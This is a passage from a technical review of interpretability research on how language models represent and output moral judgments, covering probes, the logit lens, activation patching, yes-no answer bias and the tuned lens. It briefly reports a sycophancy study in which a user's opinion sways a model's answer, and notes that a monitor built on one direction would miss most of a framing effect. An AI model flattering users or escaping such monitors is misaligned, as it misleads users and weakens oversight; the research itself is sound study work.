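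A subtler version of the objection is that the probes may be detecting emotional charge, since immoral acts tend to be unpleasant as well. Yu and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment scorer over their scenarios and found no uniform difference between moral and conventional ones. On average, the loyalty scenarios were more positive and the authority scenarios more negative. Their foundation directions are therefore unlikely to be one shared direction for unpleasantness. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine similarity between probe directions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.26 among the six foundation probes and 0.013 among the six non-moral probes. The foundation probes share a component that is missing from non-moral probes such as those for tense and topic, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this component is moral or emotional.

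Xu and colleagues ran two checks on their ETHICS probes, and the probes did poorly on both. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two wordings correlated only weakly. Pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the models' preference for the answer letter A or B but did not make their moral answers more accurate. The accuracy curves may therefore show, at least in part, the depth at which the benchmark's phrasing and answer format become readable.

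### Whether the middle-layer claim survives

Sorted by label, the depths are as follows.

| Label | Study | Position read | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | Reblitz-Richardson | Average over tokens | Near-perfect from the first layer |
| Moral foundation (alignment with sparse features) | Yu and colleagues | Last token | Peak at 0.47–0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, elsewhere in Qwen |
| Mix of ethical theories | Huang and colleagues | Last token of each reasoning step | Best at 0.78 in Llama-3.3-70B, 0.21 in Qwen2.5-72B |
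| Acceptability, decided by context | Reblitz-Richardson | Average over tokens | Best at 0.44–0.63 |
| Acceptability, commonsense questions | Xu and colleagues | Final position | Best at 0.59–0.65 in Gemma-3-4B, steady rise in Llama-3.3-70B |

The description "mainly in middle layers" fits acceptability fairly well, except in the largest models, if "middle" includes layers up to about two thirds of the way up. It is wrong for moral topic and too simple for foundations and theories.

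But these are mostly the depths where a probe does best, and acceptability may be readable well above chance many layers earlier. The result also depends on which token position the probe reads. The prompts within one part of the ETHICS benchmark all end with the same request for an answer, so a probe at the final position must start at chance and can improve only after attention heads move information about the act there. Averaging over tokens removes this delay.

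### Judgment and answer

Probing at the final position raises another problem, because the hidden state just before the model answers may contain both an assessment of the act and preparation for the word "Yes" or "No". If the question is always "Is this acceptable?", the two are correlated, and a probe can use either.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, separated them by changing the question. Models judged whether a proposed answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another (entailment), and whether a response was safe. None of these tasks tests moral acceptability, though safety is closely related. The main experiments used instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

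The researchers first asked the model the ordinary question, such as "Is the proposed answer correct?", and saved the last layer's hidden state just before the answer. The probe direction w was the average state for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. They then applied the same direction to hidden states from the negated question, "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

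Negation lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.650 for correctness, from 0.866 to 0.504 for entailment and from 0.903 to 0.480 for safety. A direction that tracked only the assessment would have kept its score, while one that tracked only the coming "Yes" or "No" would have dropped far below 0.5, provided that the model handled the negation properly. Most results lie between these two, which suggests that the directions tracked a mixture of both. On trivia questions in Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell to 0.174, so there the direction mostly tracked the answer word.

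To remove the part that depends on the answer format, Jang and colleagues gave the model the same input with two different instructions and subtracted one hidden state from the other. The input is identical, so the difference reflects the instruction. Over many inputs these differences concentrated in a few directions, typically eight. If the columns of a matrix E are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, the corrected probe is

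w′ = w − E Eᵀ w

Finding E requires no labels, which explains the title, but fitting w does. For this step, the researchers used examples of negation from the other tasks and left out the negated question of the task being tested. With the corrected probe, the AUROC under negation was 0.802 for correctness, 0.827 for entailment and 0.891 for safety. Probes trained directly on the negated questions scored about the same (0.805, 0.827 and 0.881).

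For correctness, they repeated this at several depths:

| Depth | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.699 | 0.786 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| Negated question | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.632 | 0.650 |
| Negated question, corrected probe | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.802 |

At half depth, the uncorrected probe works equally well for both questions. The answer format begins to interfere with the probe by 0.75 depth, and most of the drop in performance has occurred by 0.90. Part of the assessment is available before the question appears, since a probe on the last layer already reached 0.741 at the last token of the proposed answer.

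The direction also affects the model's answers. Adding it at a depth of 0.75 shifted the logit difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" responses by 2.39 per standard deviation, while random directions had almost no effect. When the letter B meant "correct", adding the direction at a depth of 0.90 pushed the answer slightly the wrong way, as one would expect if the direction had become tied to particular response symbols.

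Jang and colleagues also fitted the direction to the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers instead of the benchmark's labels. They then looked at inputs where the model expressed opposite judgments under the ordinary and negated questions. On these inputs, the corrected probe used the hidden state from the negated question to predict the model's answer to the ordinary one, with an AUROC of 0.953. They conclude that the judgment stayed the same and the model failed to express it. A more cautious reading is that the hidden state retains what the model would have answered to the ordinary question, because the probe learned to predict that answer. Under both readings, a wrong final answer does not show that the hidden state lacked the information.

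If moral verdicts behave like this, a late-layer probe trained on "Is this acceptable?" partly detects the answer "Yes" and would give misleading results on "Is this wrong?" A probe from the middle of the network would be safer. A model could also have a stable assessment at half depth while the answer word is still undecided. Checking this for moral questions would take only a second version of each prompt.

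Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a gap between probe and answer on a moral subject, though for motives rather than acceptability. They told Gemma 4 12B about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and asked it to rate the physician's possible motives. They also applied probes, trained on texts that state a motive outright, at the position just before the rating. They scaled both measures so that 1 is the level of texts stating the motive and 0 is the level of texts stating an opposite motive. When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, concern for others scored 0.05 on the probe and 0.79 in the rating. The two measures did not differ significantly for intent to harm the colleague (0.10 on the probe and −0.02 in the rating).

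Wu and Shi infer that the model represents little concern for others and adds it when it answers. But the probe may just be poor at detecting motives implied in a story. When Wu and Shi inserted a sentence about the two doctors competing for a position, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03.

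## The logit lens on moral verdicts: a late turn in Gemma-3-4B

The logit lens applies the model's final step to the output of an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Unlike a trained probe, it needs no labels or training, and it uses only the direction that separates the answer words. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020.

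### From a middle layer to "Yes" or "No"

For a yes-or-no question, the calculation at layer l goes like this:

1. Take the hidden state h(l) at the final position.
2. Apply the final normalisation (RMSNorm in Gemma).
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding columns for "Yes" and "No", and subtract the second score from the first.

gap(l) = logit(Yes at layer l) − logit(No at layer l)

At the last layer this is the model's actual verdict gap, so the curve always ends at the right value.

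In an invented example, each hidden state has two entries and all of RMSNorm's learned weights equal 1. The state (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.2, 1.4). If the column for "Yes" minus the column for "No" is (2, −1), the gap is 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0, which leans towards "No". The state (2, 14) gives the same gap because normalisation discards the length. The lens therefore measures the size of the Yes-or-No component relative to everything else in the hidden state. If later layers add unrelated components, the reading shrinks even though the Yes-or-No component has not changed.

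The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, so the direction that means "Yes rather than No" at layer 34 must mean the same at layer 10. This is partly plausible, because each layer adds to a running sum, and anything written along that direction at layer 10 stays there unless a later layer cancels it. But the model could hold its verdict along some other direction and convert it just before the output. The lens would then read zero even though the verdict was fully present, which makes a flat stretch of the curve much harder to interpret than a rise. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are designed to correct for such differences between layers.

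### A hundred events, each told three ways

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz applied the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B in *Decoded but Unused*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. Half of their events come from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. One is the death of Hodor, a servant who holds a door shut so that others can escape. In the sympathetic telling, he has served the family all his life and does not hesitate. In the condemning telling, the family breaks his mind, uses him as a tool and leaves him to die, and he could not have refused. The abstract telling mentions only an agent with diminished capacity who did not consent, and parties who escape.

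These two tellings differ in tone and also invite judgments of different acts, so a reader could consistently admire Hodor and condemn the family. In another event, the sympathetic narrator is the man who unleashes a weapon on most of the world's population, and the condemning narrator is a boy it kills.

The paired verdict gap (the sympathetic score minus the condemning score) measures how far the verdict moves between the two tellings, and some of that movement is a response to different facts. It does not measure whether the model rates an act as acceptable. The instruction-tuned model's average score was about −12 on the condemning tellings, a firm "No", and +0.10 on the sympathetic ones, which is roughly even. The framing effect was therefore very large, but the sympathetic tellings produced little approval.

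The base model behaved very differently:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Paired verdict gap, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Events with a positive gap | 51% | 83% |
| Best probe accuracy | 0.92 (layer 25) | 0.97 (layer 14) |

The researchers trained the probe to distinguish sympathetic from condemning accounts and tested it on events held out of its training. It scored at least 0.85 at every layer of both models. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that the base model already represents moral framing but does not use it, and that instruction tuning connects this representation to the answer.

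The probe is weak evidence that the model represents moral framing. The tellings differ in narrator, vocabulary and style, and a probe can use any of these differences. Its accuracy of 0.85 after the first layer suggests that it does.

The "does not use it" part depends on the answer format. A base model need not continue a story and a question with "Yes" or "No", and the narrow interval shows that this one's verdict gap hardly responded to anything. Base models do react to moral content when they complete a sentence. Liga and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time on moral minimal pairs and added up the effects. In five of seven model families and sizes, the total was 13 to 48% smaller after instruction tuning, and in the other two it was 13 and 20% larger. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't generally create the link between an act and a moral word, though it may teach the model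 to connect a story to "Yes" and "No".

The large shift in the tuned model holds up better. On ten events with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, the paired gap was +10.78, and it was positive for all ten. Replacing the names in the 40 main *Attack on Titan* events reduced the gap from 8.96 to 6.19, so nearly a third of the gap on those events depended on the model recognising the story, or at least the names.

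For 17 events the gap was reversed, with a harsher verdict after the sympathetic telling. The researchers labelled the narrative perspective of all 100 events without looking at the model's responses. In 15 of the 17, a wrongdoer tells the sympathetic version in the first person. Without those 15, the average gap rises to 15.22, which implies an average of about −5 among them. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz take this to mean that the model responds more to the depicted act than to the narrator's attitude. If they are right, the model won't reliably judge the telling labelled "sympathetic" more favourably.

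The shift was positive in all nine of the other instruction-tuned models tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. It ranged from 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B. Model size did not predict it well, since Gemma-2-2B shifted by 13.75 and Gemma-2-27B by 5.46. The comparison with a base model covers only Gemma-3-4B.

### Where the curves part

In the tuned Gemma-3-4B, the lens curves for the three tellings look the same through the first 20 or so of the 34 layers. Then they separate, and by the output the sympathetic and condemning curves are far apart. In the base model, the difference stays flat across all layers. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz judged the separation by eye rather than with an onset rule, so "about layer 20" marks where the curves stop looking the same and is not directly comparable to a half-height onset from another study.

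A second measurement puts the turn slightly later. The researchers subtracted the average condemning hidden state from the average sympathetic one at each layer, which gives a framing direction. They then computed its cosine with the judgment direction, the unembedding column for "Yes" minus the column for "No":

ρ(l) = cos(framing direction at layer l, judgment direction)

In the tuned model, ρ stayed below 0.05 through layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 (depth 0.74) and then fell. In the base model, it was 0.04 at layer 25 and never exceeded 0.052 in absolute value. Random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so the base model's values are close to noise, while 0.31 is clearly above it. The alignment at layer 25 of the tuned model is still modest, since the angle is 72 degrees and only about 9% of the framing direction's squared length lies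 along the judgment direction.

It may seem odd that ρ falls after layer 25 while the lens curves remain far apart. The two are related, though. If both tellings produce hidden states of similar size, and one ignores the learned weights in the normalisation, the distance between the lens curves is roughly

ρ × |framing direction| × |judgment direction| / root mean square of the hidden state

The distance can therefore grow while ρ falls, as long as the framing difference becomes larger relative to the rest of the hidden state. The framing difference points most closely towards "Yes" at layer 25, but the verdict is not necessarily complete there.

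The exact layer also seems specific to this model. All ten tuned models had a peak cosine above 0.20, but in Llama-3.1-8B the peak of 0.25 came at layer 29 of 32, a depth of 0.91. Liga and colleagues used shorter prompts and more answer words, and also found that the verdict gap appears late in Gemma models.

### Patching works where the lens shows almost nothing

At layer 20 (depth 0.59), the hidden state at the final position already affects the verdict, although the lens curves have barely begun to separate and ρ is still below 0.05. A researcher using only the lens would miss this effect. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched that position at this layer, using the 83 events whose two tellings differed by at least 2 logits. Copying the hidden state from the condemning run into the sympathetic run recovered 0.885 of the difference between the two answers, and copying in the opposite direction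 recovered 0.521.

These figures are for the hidden state that enters layer 20. For the state that leaves it, they are 0.918 and 0.565. Layer 20 therefore contributes little, and most of the decisive information had reached the final position earlier. The researchers patched at only this layer, so it is unknown how much earlier the information arrived.

By layer 20 a condemnation is mostly settled, but a favourable verdict is not. For an event with average scores, the patch from the condemning run would move the sympathetic answer from +0.1 to about −10.7, almost the full condemning verdict. The patch from the sympathetic run would move the condemning answer from −12.1 to −5.7, which still makes "No" about 300 times as probable as "Yes". When the researchers kept only the 65 events with a difference of at least 4 logits, the two recoveries were 0.787 and 0.234.

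The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the model's default answer of "No", which a patch towards "No" reinforces. Another possible reason is that the later layers can still use information from the rest of the text, so a condemning text may continue to shift the answer towards "No" after the patch.

The more puzzling part is how a hidden state can carry most of a verdict that the lens cannot read. An ablation experiment provides an answer. For each event, the researchers took the difference between the hidden states of the two tellings, and they found the four directions that best summarise these differences across events. They then removed various directions from the hidden states and recorded how much the paired verdict gap shrank:

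| Layer | Judgment direction removed | Four framing directions removed, at right angles to judgment | Four random directions removed (largest of 20 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, removing the one direction the lens uses, "Yes" minus "No", has no more effect than removing random directions. The information that will decide the answer is already present, but almost all of it lies at right angles to that direction. At layer 28, the judgment direction alone accounts for most of the effect.

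The 82% at layer 20 is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose the four directions because the tellings differ along them, then tested them on the same 100 events. Removing such directions should shrink the gap, and random directions are an easy baseline to beat because they contain little of the difference. The rise from 20% to 81% in the judgment column doesn't have this problem, because the unembedding fixes that direction in advance.

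Much of the conversion seems to happen in a few attention heads. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz scored each head in layers 10 to 25 by how far its output moved towards "Yes" between the condemning and the sympathetic telling. The strongest heads were in layers 23 and 24, just before the peak in ρ. Replacing the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages reduced the paired gap by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Doing the same to ten random heads changed it by only 0.23 on average. Another ten heads counteracted the shift, and replacing their outputs raised the gap to 14.65.

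Here too the researchers selected and tested the heads on the same events, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a distance of 7.8 standard deviations from the random heads. They also selected heads that write along the judgment direction, so the search could only find the stage that the lens already shows. Whatever assembled the information before layer 20 remains unidentified.

It is likely that by layer 20 the final position has collected most of what distinguishes the tellings, and that heads in layers 23 to 25 then turn it into a preference for an answer word. The patch at layer 20 changes the answer while leaving all earlier positions unchanged, so the later heads must either read from the final position itself or use its hidden state to select which parts of the story they attend to. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

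*Shingeki no Features* (April 2026), an earlier analysis from the same project, also found the late turn, though it seems to reach a different conclusion about causes. Across 40 *Attack on Titan* events, the framing and judgment directions were at right angles for 65% of the layers, then partly aligned at layer 23. But adding the average framing direction to the hidden state recovered less than 5% of the judgment gap, and the analysis concluded that no single direction accounts for the effect.

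That result is compatible with the later patching, because copying a hidden state transfers everything in it, including whatever is specific to the event, while the average direction contains only what the events have in common. The ablation needed four directions, which also suggests that a single direction captures only part of the effect. A monitor or intervention built on one "framing direction" would miss most of it.

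In the April analysis, the best probe reached 80% after controls for writing style, which suggests that style contributed to the later study's 0.97. The analysis also reports a gap of 20 logits opening at layer 23, while the output shift for the 40 *Attack on Titan* events in the later paper is 8.96. If the two numbers measure the same quantity, the lens more than doubled the size of the verdict at layer 23. This is quite possible, because the lens is calibrated only at the last layer.

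### The same order on other tasks

Patching also gives an earlier layer than the lens on non-moral tasks. In the sycophancy experiment by Chen and colleagues, the user's opinion began to affect the answer about five layers before the lens showed it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a shorter lag on multiple-choice questions. One of their tasks states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours under the letters A to D. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, patching the final position at layer 24 with its activations from another run switched the answer to that run's letter. With the lens, the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a model needs a couple of layers to turn an encoded choice into a higher score for a word.

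*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a far larger lag of more than 20 layers, but it is a weaker parallel. The study covers 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf averaged the hidden states for prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for prompts without them, and added the resulting "function vector" to the hidden states of new prompts. The vector worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, while the correct answer became readable through the lens only at layers 28 to 32.

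However, a function vector specifies which task to do, and the model still has to compute the answer, so one would expect an early effect and a late answer. Nadaf also compared the steered model's accuracy with lens readings from runs without steering, in which the model sometimes could not do the task at all. The moral patching experiment is closer to Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment because it moves a particular answer from one run to another.

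### The choice of answer words

Every lens reading depends on the words that the researcher chooses to compare. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the cosine measurement in the tuned Gemma-3-4B with other pairs of words, on the same hidden states:

| Largest cosine with the framing direction | Words compared |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | Yes / No |
| 0.29 | yes / no |
| 0.17 | acceptable / unacceptable |
| 0.16 | True / False |
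| 0.14 | true / false |
| 0.11 | correct / incorrect |
| 0.09 | right / wrong, and also good / bad |
| 0.07 | justified / unjustified |
| 0.03–0.05 | Five neutral pairs, such as cat / dog |

All nine evaluative pairs score above the neutral ones, which they take as evidence of a general evaluative signal that is not tied to "Yes" and "No". But "justified / unjustified" comes last of the nine, barely above "north / south" at 0.051, even though the question in these experiments is whether the actions are justified. The pairs at the top are mostly words that could answer a yes-or-no question. So at the final position, the framing difference seems to become mainly a preference for the reply the model is about to give, with only a small component along moral vocabulary.

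Using "right" and "wrong" with the lens would have given a cosine of 0.09 instead of 0.31. By the formula above, the distance between the curves would then be less than a third as large, assuming the judgment directions are about equally long. The choice of words may also change the layer, since the peaks for the nine evaluative pairs range from layer 17 to layer 25, a spread of almost a quarter of the network.

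Unusual answer words can also delay a lens reading. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the hidden states of Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct letters only in late layers. A lens restricted to Q, Z, R and X would have made the decision look late, even though part of the delay came from matching the decision to its letter.

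To check whether the signal at layer 25 is just pleasantness, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. The cosine with "Yes" minus "No" at layer 25 was 0.02. When they followed these descriptions with the moral question, "Are these actions justified?", the cosine was −0.01. Pleasant wording alone evidently does not produce the alignment. But the question makes little sense after a description of a meal, so there may have been no verdict to detect. A harder test would compare pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of morally similar acts.

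### Yes-no bias

A model may also favour "Yes" or "No" whatever the question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with chat models on moral dilemmas and everyday conflicts, some of which were phrased in two ways, asking about doing something and about not doing it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" phrasings, while those of four models differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points and leaned towards "no".

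This bias seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had a strong yes-no bias and the pretrained version did not. This resembles the contrast in Gemma-3-4B and supports the suspicion that instruction tuning changes how a model uses "yes" and "no" as well as how it uses moral framing.

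Other answer formats have similar problems. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that rewriting questions into a yes-or-no format significantly changed models' answers across tasks in English, German and Polish. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that moral choices shifted when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

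Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes with 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models and 20 dilemmas. The basic step is to ask about one course of action twice, once so that "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?") and once so that "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). If the model endorses the course with probability p₊ in the first case and p₋ in the second, then

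stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model endorses a course of action 30% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", and 90% of the time when endorsing it means answering "no". Its bias is −0.6, strongly towards "no", but its stance is +0.2, slightly in favour of the action. Someone who used only the first wording would have recorded a rejection.

Huang also varied the order of the printed options, which split the bias into a part due to the word and a part due to its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when the answers were labelled A and B in balanced order, it still preferred the affirmative answer with a strength of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1, a preference that balancing "yes" against "no" would not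 have revealed.

A constant bias matters most in lens curves for single prompts. Gemma-3-4B's lean towards "No" on the abstract tellings could reflect a moral verdict on the events, many of which are atrocities, or a bias against the word "Yes", or both. If a layer adds a preference for "No" to every prompt, the lens curve shifts towards "No" at that layer even when no moral verdict has been formed.

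The paired gap fully cancels a constant bias only if it is computed from logits. In the model that Huang fitted to the data, a framing bias shifts the logit by the same amount for every dilemma, but its effect on the probability is large near 0.5 and vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If Gemma-3-4B behaves this way, subtracting probabilities would remove only part of the bias.

Neither subtraction shows whether the late rise in the lens curve reflects the moral judgment or the word used to answer. Telling them apart would require asking the question both ways, as Jang and colleagues did with their probes. If the curves for "Are these actions justified?" and "Are these actions unjustified?" separate at the same layer with opposite signs, the lens is showing where the model turns a judgment into a reply. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz did not run the reversed question, which would take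 another pass over the same 100 events with their setup.

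## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens: two corrections and what each measures

At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, most of what decides the verdict lies at right angles to the direction "Yes" minus "No", where the logit lens cannot read it. A matrix that turns the relevant directions towards the answer words would make this information readable, and the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both apply such a matrix before the model's final step. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to reproduce the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens computes its matrix from derivatives, which measure how much small changes at one layer affect the last layer.

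### An affine map for each layer

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) set out to correct two faults of the logit lens. First, it skips the remaining layers, which treats their combined output as zero. Those layers may add much the same vector to every hidden state, whatever the text, and the final step may depend on that vector. Second, it doesn't account for the fact that layers can represent the same information along different directions, as they seem to in Gemma-3-4B.

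The tuned lens therefore transforms the hidden state h before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The vector b makes up for the missing average output, and the matrix A changes the coordinates. Together they form an affine map. Each layer has its own map, while the model's weights stay fixed. In Gemma-3-4B, each map would have about 6.6 million parameters.

Training compares two distributions over the vocabulary at each position of a text: the model's final prediction p and the lens's prediction q. The loss is the KL divergence between them:

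KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all words of p(word) × log(p(word) / q(word))

Training needs no labels, because the target is whatever the model ends up predicting, right or wrong.

Belrose and colleagues started with A as the identity and b as zero, which gives the logit lens. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. They used validation text from the model's original training where they could, and otherwise mostly the Pile, a large general collection of text. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used the same training procedure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B, also with text from the Pile. Moral verdicts must be a tiny share of such text, so the maps mostly reflect other kinds of prediction.

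### What the 2023 tests showed

The logit lens failed badly on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. On an excerpt from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even though Belrose and colleagues ran the model's last layer before decoding. The tuned lens gave interpretable predictions at earlier layers. Someone using the logit lens to look for an onset in this model would therefore find the layer where the lens starts to work. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token.

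The researchers also measured each lens's bias by averaging each word's probability over many positions and comparing these averages with those of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens. Bias affects the verdict gap on a single prompt because a lens that generally favours "right" over "wrong" shifts every reading towards "right".

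Low bias is only weak evidence that a lens shows what a layer contains. A lens that gave every input the same prediction, with each word at its average frequency, would have no bias by this definition. The tuned lens can come close to this in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examined a tuned lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, A was practically the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b alone. Since b is the same for every input, it carries no information about the act. Subtracting the readings for the two versions of a minimal pair removes most of b's effect, but not all of it, because the normalisation comes after b is added.

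Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on directions that affect the model's prediction. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and measured how much its final prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

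Another test checked whether the same change shifted the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction towards the same words. The researchers replaced the values along the lens's ten most important directions with those from a different text. In Pythia 160M, the two shifts agreed more at later layers, and at every layer the agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

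A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna. Its KL divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. A comparison like the one between the base and instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B could therefore use one lens for both models, which would rule out separate lens training as the cause of any difference between the curves.

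### Two axes

None of these tests used moral verdicts, and none shows whether a layer has computed an answer or only contains something that predicts it. The earlier example with two-entry hidden states and no normalisation shows the difference. Its middle layer represents acceptable acts as (1, 0) and unacceptable ones as (−1, 0), so a probe works perfectly there while the logit lens shows a gap of 0. A later layer adds three times the first entry to the second, which is the only entry used to compute the output, and this produces the final gap of 3 or −3.

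Training the tuned lens on the middle layer can produce a map that rotates the first axis onto the second and stretches it by three, so that (x, y) becomes (−3y, 3x). The lens then shows the full verdict, 3 for acceptable acts and −3 for unacceptable ones, and the middle layer does contain that verdict.

Now suppose the first entry depends only on whether the prompt contains a harm word such as "stealing". It is −1 if the prompt contains one and 1 if it does not. In 90% of prompts, the entry matches the verdict the model eventually reaches. In the other 10%, the context leads the model to the opposite verdict, as it might when someone steals medicine for a dying child. Later layers combine the word with the context, but the middle layer has not done so yet.

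The logit lens still shows 0, and the probe is right 90% of the time. The reading of the tuned lens follows from its loss. If the only possible answers are "acceptable" and "wrong", a final gap of 3 gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.953. Over all prompts without a harm word, the average final probability of "acceptable" is

0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.862

The lens minimizes the expected KL divergence by predicting this average, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.862 / 0.138), or 1.8. On a typical prompt, the tuned lens therefore shows 60% of the final verdict gap at a layer where no verdict exists. A rule that places the onset where the gap reaches half its final value would place it at this layer.

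### Does the tuned lens uncover a verdict or anticipate it?

Belrose and colleagues interpret the tuned lens's output as a prediction that the model holds at that layer and refines later. On this view, if a verdict becomes readable at an earlier layer with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, it was already present at that earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the model's output. Both arguments start from true premises, but their conclusions go further than those premises support.

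The argument for uncovering is that the lens is trained only to match the model's own output, so training does not reward it for encoding information that the model lacks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) relies on the same argument. It holds for the model as a whole, but not for a single layer. In the harm-word example, the map encodes the fact that prompts with harm words usually end in "wrong". That fact comes from what the later layers did with the training text, and the middle layer's hidden state does not contain it.

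The lens's affine map can't make the meaning of one word depend on another, which limits what it can compute. But it can add up many cues, and a weighted sum of harm words and kind words may predict a good share of verdicts. So even though the map is simple, a verdict the lens shows at a layer may not have been a verdict there already, although the information behind it must have been present.

Some experiments support the uncovering side. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gave language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose ideal next-token probabilities can be calculated. At early and middle layers, the tuned lens came closer to these probabilities than the model's final output did. Belrose and colleagues found something similar when prompts contained wrongly answered examples. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's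 answers were most accurate at an early layer, while the models' final answers were no better than guessing.

A lens that only copied the final output could not do this. But these results don't rule out anticipation, because the lens learns which outputs *usually* follow from a hidden state. Prompts full of wrong answers are rare in ordinary text, so the usual output may well be the correct one. In the Markov experiment, some of the advantage could also come from averaging, because a lens trained this way approximates the mean of many final predictions, which is less noisy than a single one.

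The argument for anticipation begins with the same training target. Using any feature that correlates with the final prediction can reduce the loss, whether or not the model has drawn a conclusion from it yet, but the correlation has to occur in the training text. A link between "stealing" and "wrong" that matters only after "is morally" may be too rare among 65 million tokens to shape the map. Even a strong correlation does not mean that an early reading is a forecast. In the example where the first entry is the verdict, that entry predicts the output perfectly because the later layer converts it into the output.

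In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". Their lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from a depth of 0.38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in its ranking at some layers. The early "red" looks like anticipation, although the researchers picked their prompts to illustrate this problem. The model could also, in principle, have had a rough preference for "red" before it identified Mars.

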